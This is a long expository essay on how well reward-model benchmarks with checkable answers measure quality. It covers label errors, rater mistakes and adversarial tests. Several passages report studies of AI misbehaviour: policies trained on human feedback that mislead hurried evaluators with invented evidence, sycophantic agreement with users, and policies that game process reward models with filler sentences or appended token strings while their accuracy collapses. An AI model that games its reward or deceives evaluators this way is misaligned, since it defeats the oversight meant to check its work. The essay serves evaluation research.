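A checker that compares final answers doesn't check how the policy reached them. Cobbe and colleagues noticed in 2021 that some of their accepted solutions were badly reasoned, and Wang, Guo and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens in *PRIME*. They had several models answer 2,500 questions in science, engineering and mathematics, and people checked the derivations. In 16.98 per cent of the responses, the final answer was correct but the derivation was flawed. The rate must be higher among the responses a checker would accept, because the 16.98 per cent is a share of all responses,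 including those with wrong answers. It could be lower on easier questions, where models have less need to guess.

Guessing can account for many of the correct responses to multiple-choice questions. Suppose that a policy either knows the answer or picks an option at random, and that 40 per cent of its responses are correct. With ten options, as in most of MMLU-Pro, it knows the answer a third of the time, and about 17 per cent of its correct responses are guesses. With four options, as in GPQA, it knows the answer only 20 per cent of the time, and half of its correct responses are guesses. These figures are rough, because real policies can often rule out some of the options.

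A pair made from a lucky guess and an unlucky one contains two bad arguments, so a reward model that judges only the quality of the reasoning would have to choose at random. This may partly explain why no reward model or LLM judge in PPE's main results gets above 63 per cent on GPQA, while the best reaches 81 per cent on MMLU-Pro and 86 per cent on MATH. GPQA's questions are also very hard, and that alone could explain the low scores.

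Strictly speaking, the checker makes no error in these cases, because the final answer is correct. The problem comes from assuming that the response with the correct answer is the better one. If one solution reaches the right answer because two mistakes cancel out, and another is sound until it drops a minus sign in the last line, the checker marks only the first correct. A teacher might well give the second more credit, and a reward model that agreed with the teacher would lose a point.

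### What random errors do to a score

Let a be a reward model's true pairwise accuracy, and suppose that a share e of the labels is reversed at random. The reward model gets credit when it is right and the label is right, or when it is wrong and the label is wrong too:

measured accuracy = a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e

Wrong gold labels lower a reward model's measured accuracy more when its true accuracy is higher. If 5% of the labels are wrong (e = 0.05), a reward model with a true accuracy of 0.60 scores 0.59, one with a true accuracy of 0.90 scores 0.86, and a perfect one scores 0.95.

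Label errors shrink the gap in measured accuracy between any two reward models by the same proportion, 2e, which here is 10 per cent. But differences between highly accurate models become much harder to see. A reward model with a true accuracy of 0.96 makes twice as many mistakes as one with 0.98. Their measured accuracies are 0.914 and 0.932, so the weaker one appears to make only about a quarter more mistakes.

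Pairs in which both responses are right have a similar effect. If they make up a share t of the test and the reward model is equally likely to choose either response, the measured accuracy is a(1 − t) + t/2. This is the formula above with e = t/2, so a test with 10 per cent such pairs changes the measured accuracy as much as one with 5 per cent reversed labels.

Anyone who knows e can undo the effect:

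a = (measured accuracy − e) / (1 − 2e)

The highest average on the correctness half of PPE is 0.69, for the reward model Athene-RM-70B. If 5 per cent of the labels were reversed at random, the model's true accuracy would be 0.71. Random errors at that rate can't explain why the scores are so low.

### Errors that favour the wrong reward model

Random errors in the gold labels shrink the differences between reward models' scores, but on average they don't change the ranking unless more than half of the labels are wrong. Errors that follow a pattern can change the ranking when far fewer labels are wrong.

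In an old puzzle, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs 10 cents, but the correct answer is 5 cents. If the answer key lists 10 cents, the checker accepts solutions that make this mistake and rejects correct ones. A reward model then gets full marks for scoring the wrong solutions above the correct ones, and none for doing the reverse.

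To see how much this can matter, take a careful reward model that picks the truly better response in 90 per cent of all pairs. A gullible one manages 85 per cent on ordinary pairs, but when a pair contains a persuasive mistake it prefers the mistake nine times out of ten. If 10 per cent of the pairs contain such a mistake and the key endorses it every time, the scores come out like this:

| | True accuracy | Measured accuracy |
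|---|---|---|
| Careful reward model | 0.90 | 0.82 |
| Gullible reward model | 0.775 | 0.855 |

In this example, the worse reward model gets the higher score once about 6 per cent of the pairs have this kind of error, which is close to the error rate in MMLU. Most errors in answer keys are probably less one-sided, since a wrong answer marked correct because of a typing error isn't especially persuasive. But a developer who chose between the two on these scores would train a policy on the reward model that is easier to fool.

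Some checker errors follow a pattern. *Checking the Checkers* describes one checker that accepts answers that are off by one whenever the correct number is 10,000 or more. Off-by-one errors are common in counting problems, and a solution that makes one can be correct everywhere else. Mistaken rejections also follow patterns. If a checker rejects correct answers written in words, a reward model that favors bare numbers will score better without being any better at mathematics.

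The errors also cluster by prompt. The review cites a correlation of 0.53 between checker failures on eight responses to the same prompt, where 0 means the failures are independent and 1 means all eight fail or none do. Part of this correlation may arise because some prompts are harder than others. But PPE draws five pairs from each prompt, so one wrong answer key can make all five labels wrong. Adding pairs from the same prompts would do little to average out these errors, so a test needs more prompts.

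### Are these labels better than human votes?

For mathematics, labels from a checker are generally more accurate than those in the older preference datasets. By the arithmetic above, a checker that rejects 14 per cent of correct answers and accepts almost no wrong ones does about as much harm as reversing 6 per cent of the labels when the policy is right half the time, and 18 per cent when it is right 80 per cent of the time. A perfect reward model would therefore score between 82 and 94 per cent, compared with at most 60 to 70 per cent on the older preference datasets. But estimates of bad labels in those datasets range from 4 to 48 per cent, so the cleanest of them may still be more accurate than a poor checker.

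For the hardest science questions, checkable labels may be no more reliable than votes. In the physics benchmarks, 13 to 60 per cent of questions are defective, about the same range as the estimates for votes, although not every defect reverses a label.

However, errors in an answer key are easier to correct than errors in human votes. The physicists who wrote the TheoPhysEval problems could go back to their calculations, find the mistake and change the key. The most accurate judge on PPE's human votes, an ensemble of language models, agrees with 68.6 per cent of them. Some of the other 31.4 per cent must be the ensemble's mistakes and some must be votes that another rater would have cast differently, but there is no calculation to check that would show which are which.

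## Do people always prefer the correct answer?

People don't always prefer the correct answer. They often can't tell which answer is correct, and someone who can may still have good reason to want the other response. This is a problem for tests with checkable answers, which count a reward model as wrong whenever it scores an incorrect response above a correct one. Frick and colleagues made it a "general assumption" of PPE that "expert humans would always prefer correct answers over incorrect ones". They had no expert choices to test this against, because they avoided expert annotators to keep annotators' biases out of the labels.

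The argument from a checker's label to what people want has three premises:

1. The response that the checker marks right is correct, and the one it marks wrong is incorrect.
2. Given a correct and an incorrect response to the same prompt, an informed person wants the correct one.
3. A good reward model gives the higher score to the response that an informed person wants.

If all of these hold, a good reward model scores the response marked right above the one marked wrong. Faulty checkers and answer keys undermine the first premise, and the third follows from what a reward model is for. The second, a claim about people, is the one Frick and colleagues assumed. A vote for a wrong answer that looked right doesn't refute this premise, because the rater wasn't informed. But such votes show that real raters can be much less informed than the experts in the premise.

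### Raters who can't tell which answer is correct

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether training on human feedback makes a policy's answers more correct or only more convincing. In one task, the policy answered a question about a long passage by choosing between two options and arguing for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program to solve an algorithmic problem. Both tasks had checkable answers because people working without a time limit had already determined the correct options and written tests for the programs.

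The evaluators did have a time limit. For the reading task, 35 people had three minutes per answer and could consult the passage. For the programs, ten computer science and engineering students had ten minutes each and could run the code.

Wen and colleagues tried two reward models on the reading task, one trained on Chatbot Arena votes and one on people's judgements of similar answers. For the programming task, they had too few human judgements to train a reward model, so they rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests. This imitated their evaluators, who typically wrote two or three simple tests.

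| Task and source of the reward | Change in approval | Wrong answers approved, before and after training | Evaluators' error rate, before and after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | +9.4 points | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Reading, judgements of similar answers | +6.0 points | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | +14.3 points | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

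Correctness barely changed in any of the three cases. The evaluators' error rate was 58.5 per cent on a choice between two options, which is worse than chance. They made as much effort after the policy was trained as before, using the full three minutes on the reading task both times and spending slightly longer on the trained policy's programs. But the trained policy backed its wrong answers with more convincing invented evidence, and its arguments were less often self-contradictory.

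The policies were small models that are now very old, and three minutes isn't enough for most people to read a passage of about 5,000 tokens. Wen and colleagues paid evaluators more for finding the correct answer, so the evaluators wanted to find it. The experiment therefore shows what people miss when they're rushed, and gives no reason to think they would prefer an answer they knew was wrong.

A confident tone can hide errors too. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had language models write summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, with hidden instructions that made some responses cautious and others assertive. Crowdworkers marked factual errors and were told to look facts up on Wikipedia or Google. The researchers then checked about 300 responses themselves.

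| Style | Share with a factual error, according to crowdworkers | Share with a factual error, according to the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No added instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The crowdworkers got the order backwards, reporting the most errors in the cautious responses. Those responses had the fewest, apparently because they were shorter and made fewer claims. The researchers checked few responses, so their percentages are rough, and they acknowledge that their ratings weren't strictly unbiased.

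A separate group rated each response's overall quality, and these ratings correlated with assertiveness at 0.68. This may be partly because good responses come across as assertive. In another experiment, Hosking and colleagues found that factual errors lowered a response's overall rating much less than a refusal to answer did. One group marked the errors and another gave the ratings, so it isn't clear whether the raters missed the errors or didn't mind them.

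Raters may also favour a response that agrees with the user. Researchers call a policy's tendency to agree with users sycophancy. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 compare 15,000 pairs of responses from HH-RLHF on 23 features, then estimated how each feature affected which response raters preferred. Matching the user's beliefs was one of the best predictors of their preference. Truthfulness also made a response more likely to be preferred, and no single feature changed that probability by more than about six percentage points.

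Sharma and colleagues also collected 266 misconceptions. For each one, they paired a persuasive response that endorsed it with a response that corrected it and explained why. Five crowdworkers judged each pair without internet access. They usually preferred the correction, but did so less often when the misconception was harder to recognise.

For 45 per cent of the hardest misconceptions, the reward model used to train Claude 2 scored a response that endorsed the misconception above one that corrected it with an explanation. This reward model had learned partly from human votes. When the correction had no explanation, the endorsement scored higher 95 per cent of the time across the whole set. The endorsements were unusually persuasive because the researchers had used another reward model to pick each one from 4,096 attempts. They are therefore closer to what a heavily optimised policy might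 write than to ordinary responses.

Two studies from 2026 suggest that raters are less to blame for sycophancy. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) re-examined three preference datasets, including HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena, accounting for whether the user's claim was valid. Preferred responses were somewhat more validating on average, but ties were common. The largest differences often came where agreement was appropriate, and raters who rewarded agreement in those cases weren't making a mistake.

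*Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) tracked sycophancy through the training of three families of open models. The sycophancy was largely present before preference training began, and preference training often added little or none. This weakens the claim that votes make policies sycophantic, but it doesn't show that hurried raters can recognise a correct answer.

### A rule that only looks at length

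PPE's length baseline, which favours the longer response, agrees with 59.8 per cent of the human votes. Nemotron-4-340B-Reward, a reward model with 340 billion parameters, agrees with 59.3 per cent. By this figure alone, the reward model would seem no better than choosing the longer response.

On PPE's checkable pairs, Nemotron picks the correct response 61 per cent of the time, while the length rule does no better than guessing. The contrast is greatest for code. The length rule agreed with 61.4 per cent of Chatbot Arena users' votes on code, compared with 57.9 per cent for Nemotron. But on MBPP-Plus, where wrong programs tend to be longer, it did far worse than guessing. The prompts differ, since MBPP-Plus asks for short functions and Arena users ask for all sorts of code. Still, a reward model that had learned only to favour length would do fairly well on the Arena code votes despite usually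 picking the wrong program on MBPP-Plus.

The main reason to use checkable labels is that voters and reward models can share a shortcut, such as favoring longer answers. A test based on votes then scores the reward model higher for using that shortcut. A checker that runs a program gives no credit for length.

The voters weren't necessarily wrong, though. Many Arena prompts are open-ended, and a longer response may be more complete. Analysing the votes in other ways also reveals the length rule's weaknesses. Frick and colleagues used each reward model's choices to rank the 20 language models that had written the responses. Nemotron's ranking had a correlation of 0.86 with the voters' ranking (1 would mean the same order), while the length rule's had 0.34. When voters preferred the shorter response, Nemotron also chose it 63 per cent of the time, more often than any other reward model or LLM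 judge in PPE.

### When the response marked wrong is better

Even someone who knows which response is correct can reasonably prefer the other one. Suppose a pupil asks how to find the area of a triangle with sides of 13, 14 and 15. One response draws a line from the top corner straight down to the side of length 14, shows that it divides that side into 5 and 9, and uses Pythagoras's theorem to get a height of 12. It then explains that the area is half the base times the height, but makes an arithmetic mistake in the last line and gives 82. The other response is just the correct answer, 84.

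The checker marks the second response right, because half of 14 × 12 is 84. But the pupil asked how to find the area, and only the first response explains that. A teacher could correct its mistake in a few seconds, whereas the number alone wouldn't help the pupil with the next triangle. A builder who needed the area to order tiles would want just the number. The checker would label the responses the same way for both people, even though the better response is different for each.

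Explanations also give readers a reason to believe an answer, and even a correct answer is less useful to readers who can't tell whether to trust it. In a further experiment, Wen and colleagues rewarded the policy only for being correct. The policy gave more correct answers, but human approval rose only slightly or fell. On the reading task, its explanations were generally unconvincing and led evaluators to choose "not sure".

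A similar conflict can arise with code. Suppose a programmer asks for a function that determines whether a year from 1901 to 2100 is a leap year. The first response checks that the year is divisible by 4 and not by 100. It is easy to read, but it leaves out the exception for years divisible by 400, so it gets 2000 wrong and fails a test. The second response returns true for 2000 and 2024, the only leap years in the tests, and false for every other year. It passes the tests, even though it is wrong for 47 of the 200 years and the first response is wrong for only one.

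A defender of checkable tests can fairly reply that the second program is incorrect and the checker missed it, so the first premise fails and more tests would solve the problem. But suppose the second program instead lists all 49 leap years from 1901 to 2100, which makes it correct for every year the task allows. A programmer who planned to extend the function to other centuries could still prefer the first program, because it needs only one more condition, while the list would need new entries for every century added. Someone who wanted to run the code tonight without reading it should choose the list.

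Readable code also makes mistakes easier to find. In one of Wen and colleagues' examples, before training, the policy wrote a clearly structured program that passed 58.3 per cent of the full set of tests, and evaluators easily found the error. After training, its program for the same problem passed only 26.8 per cent. The nested loops were hard to follow, so the evaluators relied on a few tests of their own, and the program passed those.

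PPE probably contains few pairs as lopsided as the lesson and the bare number. Both responses come from the same model, and the prompts for mathematics and multiple-choice questions ask for step-by-step reasoning. But one explanation can still be much clearer than the other. How often this outweighs correctness depends on how much correctness matters to the person asking. Suppose an informed person values a response at

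value = w × c + q

where c is 1 if the response is correct and 0 if it isn't, w is how much correctness matters, and q is the value of everything else. Assume that q is the same on average for correct and incorrect responses, and that the difference in q between two responses follows a normal distribution with standard deviation s. The person then prefers the incorrect response with probability

1 − Φ(w / s)

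where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.

| How much correctness matters | Informed person prefers the incorrect response | Score of a reward model that always agrees with that person |
|---|---|---|
| w = 2s | 2% | 98% |
| w = s | 16% | 84% |
| w = 0.5s | 31% | 69% |

For an exam question, w is presumably much larger than s, so there would be few exceptions. But the two could be close for a request to explain something, and a reward model could then lose many points for matching the preferences of the people it is meant to represent.

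### When correctness isn't the main request

In four of PPE's five benchmarks, the prompt clearly asks for a correct answer or a working program. The fifth, IFEval, checks whether a response follows particular instructions, which isn't always what matters most to the user. Suppose someone asks for a job application letter without commas. An awkward letter with no commas passes the check and an excellent letter with one comma fails, but many applicants would rather send the excellent one.

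Frick and colleagues dealt with this by starting every IFEval prompt with the sentence "It is extremely important that you follow all instructions exactly," so that a reward model would treat exactness as an important criterion. Their choice implies that passing the check makes a response better only if the user wants exactness. With that sentence in the prompt, the applicant has asked for exactness above almost everything else, so it is much more reasonable to expect a reward model to prefer the awkward letter.

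Sharma and colleagues tested Claude 2's reward model on the same conversations with and without an explicit request for truthful answers at the start. With best-of-N, it selected less sycophantic responses when the request was included. Some of its choices without the request may therefore have come from misjudging what the user wanted, rather than from failing to recognise the truthful response.

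Real users rarely write such a sentence, however, so a reward model that does well with it may still be poor at identifying which instructions matter in an ordinary prompt. Without the sentence, a reward model that chose the letter with one comma might have been right about what the applicant wanted.

The prompt includes a sentence saying that exactness is extremely important, yet no reward model or LLM judge in PPE's main results scores above 64 per cent on IFEval, far below the best score on MATH. Most of these failures are therefore hard to excuse as reasonable differences in taste. Running the same test without the sentence would show how much it affects the scores.

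### A version of the premise that holds

The premise can't hold for every pair of responses, but it is hard to dispute that an informed person prefers the correct response when the answer is the point of the task and other things are equal. If two responses to the South African question differ only in that one names Zuma and the other Ramaphosa, a good reward model should always choose the one with the correct name. Lambert and colleagues' demand for 100 per cent accuracy is reasonable for pairs like this.

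Two responses that a policy wrote separately usually differ in more than correctness. Sampling both from the same model makes their other qualities more similar on average, so the assumption that people prefer the correct response is safer for a large set of pairs than for any single pair. If a reward model picks the correct response in only 60 per cent of pairs from MATH, a preference for clear explanations probably isn't the only reason. But a difference between 97 and 99 per cent could come from a few pairs in which the incorrect response was more useful.

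How much a correct answer matters depends on the request as well as the subject. If someone wants the solution to a MATH problem, the correct response is the better one. If a pupil asks for help understanding the same problem, the checker's label is still accurate, but it isn't enough to determine which response is better.

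## What does a high or low score show about the reward model?

Even when the correct response is plainly better, a reward model can fail to score it higher for two reasons. It may be unable to identify the correct response, or it may identify it but base the score more on something else, such as length or polish. Pairwise accuracy therefore mixes competence, which is the ability to identify the correct response, with valuation, which is the weight correctness carries in the score relative to everything else.

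Suppose a user asks whether 91 is a prime number. One response is "No, it's 7 × 13." The other runs to three tidy paragraphs, tries 2, 3 and 5 as divisors, and concludes that 91 is prime. There are four possible kinds of reward model:

| | Correctness outweighs other features | Other features outweigh correctness |
|---|---|---|
| Can tell which response is correct | Confirms that 7 × 13 is 91 and scores the short response higher | Would find the factors if asked, but scores the long response higher because it looks thorough |
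| Can't tell | Takes the three failed divisors for a proof and scores the long response higher because it seems correct | Has no view on the factors and scores the long response higher because it looks thorough |

Three of the four reward models get this pair wrong, and the result doesn't show which of the three a developer has. If the long response had been the correct one, both reward models in the right-hand column would have gotten it right without using arithmetic.

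### Three ways to score 70 per cent

Suppose a reward model can tell which response is correct in a share k of the pairs, and in those pairs it scores the correct one higher with probability u. In the remaining pairs it goes by other features, which favour the correct response with probability h. Then

accuracy = k × u + (1 − k) × h

Very different reward models can get the same result:

| Reward model | k | u | h | Accuracy | Accuracy once told the answer |
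|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak at mathematics, always ranks correctness first | 0.4 | 1 | 0.5 | 70% | 100% |
| Good at mathematics, often swayed by polish | 0.8 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 70% | 75% |
| Always picks the longer response, which is correct in 70% of pairs | 0 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 70% | 70% |

The last column suggests an experiment in which the reward model is told the answer. This raises k to 1, so accuracy becomes u, and any remaining gap comes from how the model values responses.

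### Models that can't solve a problem judge it badly

A reward model often scores low because it can't solve the problems it is judging. When Tan and colleagues asked models to solve the JudgeBench problems directly, each model's accuracy was close to its accuracy as a judge. On code, every model was better at solving than at judging.

*Confidence as a Reward* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested eight open models from the Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families on solving MATH problems and on RewardMATH, where a model must pick the one correct solution out of ten. The correlation between the two scores was 0.83. With only eight models, a 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 0.3 to 0.97, and models from the same family aren't independent.

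Some of the correlation that Du and colleagues found comes from how they measured judging. They scored each solution by the average probability that the model gave to the text of the final answer after reading the reasoning before it, without training the model to judge or asking it for a verdict. This is close to having the model finish the problem itself.

Their other results show how easily competence can fail to reach the score. They turned one model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, into a judge in several ways:

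| How the score was obtained | RewardMATH (guessing: 10%) |
|---|---|
| Probability of the final answer | 27.1% |
| Asking whether the solution is correct | 16.6% |
| Asking for a mark out of five | 13.3% |
| Training a scalar reward model on the model's own solutions | 6.8% |

The underlying model was the same each time. Marks out of five produce many ties, which explains some of the differences, but ties don't explain the scalar reward model's result. *S2J* (2025) found a similar gap in generative reward models on PPE. Models that were better at solving problems were also better judges, but models often misjudged problems they could solve.

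Judges that lack competence make systematic errors. According to *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), an LLM judge tends to accept a wrong answer if it would have given the same one. Judges therefore overrated models less accurate than themselves and underrated more accurate ones. A reward model weaker than its policy could penalise the policy's correct answers.

### When 98 per cent falls to 20 per cent

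Several reward models scored above 95 per cent on the mathematics pairs in RewardBench. In *Evaluating Robustness of Reward Models for Mathematical Reasoning*, Kim, Kang and colleagues (2024) objected that the correct and incorrect solutions in these pairs look different, because people wrote the correct ones and GPT-4 wrote the incorrect ones. People tend to skip steps, so a reward model could score well by preferring shorter solutions, without following the mathematics.

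Kim and colleagues built RewardMATH to remove this shortcut. Each of its 483 problems has one correct solution, which GPT-4 rewrote, and nine incorrect ones from a range of models. A reward model passes only if it scores the correct solution above all nine. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *AceMath*, list results on both benchmarks, including those of their own reward model:

| Reward model | RewardBench mathematics (guessing: 50%) | RewardMATH (guessing: 10%) |
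|---|---|---|
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 98.7% | 20.5% |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 96.9% | 22.2% |
| InternLM2-7B-Reward | 94.9% | 37.3% |
| Skywork-o1-Open-PRM-7B | 78.5% | 51.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-RM-72B | 96.0% | 68.5% |
| AceMath-72B-RM | 97.1% | 68.9% |

The fall is too large to be explained only by having to beat nine solutions instead of one. If ArmoRM had a 98.7 per cent chance of winning each comparison, independently of the others, it would have passed 89 per cent of the problems. It failed so often that it must have lost at least 8.8 per cent of the individual comparisons, compared with 1.3 per cent on RewardBench. Some of the increase may come from subtler mistakes in the incorrect solutions rather than from the loss of the shortcut.

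Large reward models trained for mathematics do well on both tests, but models that scored 97 per cent on RewardBench scored anywhere from 20 to 69 per cent on RewardMATH. A surface feature of the solutions can also lower a reward model's score. Skywork-o1-Open-PRM-7B has the lowest RewardBench score in the table but scores higher than three of the others on RewardMATH. The AceMath researchers suspect that it gives lower scores to human solutions because they skip steps.

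RewardMATH may also contain a cue, other than correctness, that separates correct solutions from wrong ones. Four of the ten scalar reward models that Du and colleagues list scored below 10 per cent, the lowest at 5 per cent. Random guessing would score 10 per cent, so these models probably marked the correct solutions down for some other feature, perhaps GPT-4's style. One of the four, a model with only 1.4 billion parameters, was among the top-ranked on RewardBench, as *Evaluating Robustness of Reward Models for Mathematical Reasoning* notes.

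Generative reward models can also choose correctly for bad reasons, as their written judgements show. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) examined choices between two responses in HelpSteer3, a preference dataset. A correct choice came with a flawed critique 26 per cent of the time for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 34 per cent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 44 per cent for a reward model with 7 billion parameters. When models solved MATH500 problems, correct answers with flawed reasoning were very rare. Bad reasoning is unlikely to produce the right number, but with only two responses to choose from, it has an even chance of picking the right one.

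### Do reward models read the question?

Whether a response is correct depends on the question. In *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025) checked whether reward models use the question by deleting it and having the models score the solution alone. They mainly tested process reward models, which score each step of a solution as well as the whole.

One policy averaged 64.4 per cent on four mathematics benchmarks. Choosing the best of 16 solutions with a small process reward model raised this to 66.5 per cent. With the question deleted, the average still rose to 66.1 per cent, a gain about four-fifths as large. Deleting the question made a bigger difference for a weaker policy with a scalar reward model that judged whole solutions. Choosing the best of 8 solutions added 10.4 points with the question and 7.4 without it.

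Xu and colleagues' conclusion that reward models assess coherence more than correctness looks too strong, because their other tests show that the models used the question when they had it. When they paired each solution with a different question, the weaker policy's result fell to 24.0 per cent, slightly below the 24.8 per cent it got with no selection. Altering the numbers in the question also changed the scores a lot. The models could often work without the question because a worked solution usually repeats the important numbers, and a person could check much of the algebra from the solution alone.

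A reward model that checks only for internal consistency can't spot a sound solution to the wrong problem. If the policy rarely misreads the question, the reward model will still score well, and the test won't reveal this flaw.

### Rewording, corrupted logic and training against the score

In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) put process reward models through progressively harsher tests. They first edited solutions to mathematics problems. Some edits changed only the wording, which shouldn't affect the score. Others damaged the logic, for example by adding an assumption that wasn't in the problem, and should lower the score.

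Rewording almost always changed scores by less than 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. The effect of damaged logic depended on the reward model. Adding an unfounded assumption lowered the average score by 0.78 for Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B but only 0.15 for Skywork-o1-Open-PRM-7B. Not every such assumption ruins a solution, so a small drop isn't always a mistake. The reported results conflict for solutions paired with the wrong question. According to the text, Skywork penalised the mismatch heavily and Qwen mostly missed it, but the average drop in the summary statistics is larger for Qwen.

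Tiwari and colleagues then searched for strings of 100 tokens (words or parts of words) that would raise the scores of flawed solutions. Appending these strings to eight new flawed solutions raised the smallest Skywork model's average score from 0.31 to 0.92. The strings consisted largely of formatting marks and connectors such as "Therefore". The same attack barely changed the larger Skywork model's scores and failed on Qwen.

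Finally, they trained a small policy on problems from AIME, a hard mathematics competition, with the process reward model's score as its only reward. With the smallest Skywork model, the score rose from about 0.1 to above 0.8, while accuracy never passed 4 per cent. With Qwen, the score reached 1.0 within 100 training steps and accuracy fell to zero, because the policy had learned to write only a single sentence saying it would solve the problem step by step. That sentence scored well because Qwen scores a response by its weakest step, and a response that makes no mathematical claims has no weak step.

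To find out what the Skywork model had rewarded, the researchers reworded the trained policy's solutions without changing the mathematics. Training had raised the average score from 0.25 to 0.64, and rewording lowered it to 0.47, so style accounted for 43 per cent of the gain. Correctness can't explain the other 57 per cent, because almost none of the answers were correct.

The training test was severe, since a small policy that almost never solves an AIME problem gives the reward model few correct solutions to reward. Still, it showed that rewording, which hardly affected the scores of ordinary solutions in the first test, mattered a good deal once a policy had trained against the score. Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues found in *RewordBench* that minor changes to the input sometimes pushed other reward models' accuracy well below chance, even when no policy had trained against them.

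### What happens when the judge gets the answer?

On RM-Bench's chat questions, ArmoRM picked the correct response in 76.7 per cent of pairs when the two responses had similar styles, but in only 34.6 per cent when the incorrect response had the more elaborate style. The simplest explanation for this 42-point drop is that ArmoRM gives style too much weight, although elaborate formatting might make an error harder to notice.

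Giving the judge the correct answer tests the other half, competence. *No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues, 2025) found that LLM judges struggled on questions they couldn't answer themselves, even when their overall agreement with people looked high. Correct reference answers written by people helped a great deal. When given these, the small model Qwen 2.5 7B agreed with human annotators more closely than GPT-4o did when given machine-written references. *Reference-Guided Verdict* (2024) also reports that models could judge answers accurately on questions they had failed themselves when they could see the reference answer.

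In *Do Before You Judge* (2025), judges answered the question first and used their own answer as the reference. This made them much better at catching wrong responses when their answer was right, but led them to reject correct responses when it was wrong. In all these studies the judge's task was to grade correctness, which largely settled what it should value, so the improvement is evidence about competence.

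A judge may also ignore the reference. In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) replaced correct references with false ones and told judges to grade by them. On science questions, GPT-4o's accuracy at following the reference fell from 98.5 to 49.8 per cent, while GPT-5's fell only from 97.6 to 95.3. If a judge overrode true references in the same way, a failure of competence would look like a failure of valuation. Somewhat reassuringly, judges followed the dataset's answer about as reliably as their own on questions they had answered wrongly.

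In *Agentic Reward Modeling*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2025) added checks to ArmoRM instead of giving it the answer. One part of their system had GPT-4o mini list the factual differences between two responses, gather evidence on each difference and score both responses for accuracy. Another part wrote short programs to test whether a response met constraints such as a word limit. The system added these results to ArmoRM's score.

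| Setup | RM-Bench chat, style favours the incorrect response | JudgeBench, knowledge questions |
|---|---|---|
| ArmoRM alone | 34.6% | 51.9% |
| GPT-4o mini alone | 15.0% | 51.9% |
| ArmoRM with the checks | 60.2% | 68.2% |

GPT-4o mini generated the evidence for the factual check itself. When it used Google instead, JudgeBench accuracy fell to 60.7 per cent, perhaps because the search results contained irrelevant material. When Peng and colleagues replaced the factual check with a single overall score from GPT-4o mini, accuracy fell to 52.9 per cent. GPT-4o mini could evidently supply many of the relevant facts, but used them only when the procedure made it compare the responses claim by claim.

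The result is harder to interpret for ArmoRM itself. The checks supplied information that it may have lacked, but adding their result to the score also gave correctness more weight, so competence and valuation changed together. A cleaner experiment would put the correct answer into ArmoRM's prompt, leave its scoring unchanged and measure how many pairs it still got wrong.

*Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) also found that outside tools helped. Its harder test used *RewardMATH* problems, pairing each correct solution with one of the nine incorrect ones. Judges with tools beat those without by a wider margin on these pairs than on RewardBench's mathematics pairs, as one would expect if the harder pairs had exposed a lack of competence.

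### Which part could carry over to tasks without answers?

If anything measured on checkable tasks carries over to tasks without checkable answers, it is plausibly valuation, meaning how the reward model weighs qualities such as correctness, length and polish. A reward model that prefers a short correct proof to a long wrong one may also prefer a short, sincere condolence letter to a long, effusive one, since both choices involve resisting length and polish. Knowledge such as the fact that 91 is 7 × 13 doesn't help with choosing between the letters.

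Even this is uncertain, because a reward model could give correctness great weight whenever it can detect it and score by length the rest of the time. It would then score a condolence letter by length, since there is no correct answer to detect. Open-ended tasks resemble the pairs outside k in the formula, where u has no effect.

One objection is that competence should carry over too, because a more capable model reads everything more carefully. *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (2026) gives this limited support. Models with more general and multilingual knowledge tended to judge safety better, with average correlations of 0.62 and 0.68 on two sets of prompts, but there were many exceptions. Skill at following instructions had no significant correlation with judging on any task. In any case, a developer can measure a model's capability with an ordinary benchmark, without testing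 it as a reward model.

The reward model with the higher pairwise accuracy can therefore be the wrong choice. Suppose one reward model identifies the correct response in only 30 per cent of pairs but always ranks it first in those. If it picks at random in the rest, its accuracy is 65 per cent. Another identifies the correct response in 90 per cent of pairs but ranks a more polished wrong one higher in two out of nine of those. If it also picks at random in the rest, its accuracy is 75 per cent. The first may well be the better choice for judging letters.

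## Does a score on checkable tasks predict human preferences or the result of training?

A reward model's score on checkable tasks predicts well how accurately it will pick answers on other checkable tasks, but predicts less well which responses people vote for and how good a policy becomes after training. Many of the reported correlations depend on a few very good or very bad reward models, and shrink or disappear when those are excluded. Training results also depend on factors the score doesn't measure, such as whether the reward model and the policy started from the same language model.

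The evidence is limited. Each data point requires a full training run and an evaluation of the finished policy, so researchers have compared only a few reward models, typically between nine and 17.

### Nine reward models and 12,190 votes

Frick and colleagues ran the most direct test as part of PPE. They trained nine copies of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, each with a different reward model, and had Chatbot Arena users vote on their responses. The prompts and settings were also the same, so any difference between the nine policies beyond chance came from the reward model.

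They used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which is simpler than reinforcement learning because the policy doesn't write new responses along the way. It learns from a fixed set of preference pairs, and each update raises the probability of the chosen response relative to that of the rejected one. DPO reads a score gap off the policy's own probabilities:

gap = τ × [ log( p(chosen) / p₀(chosen) ) − log( p(rejected) / p₀(rejected) ) ]

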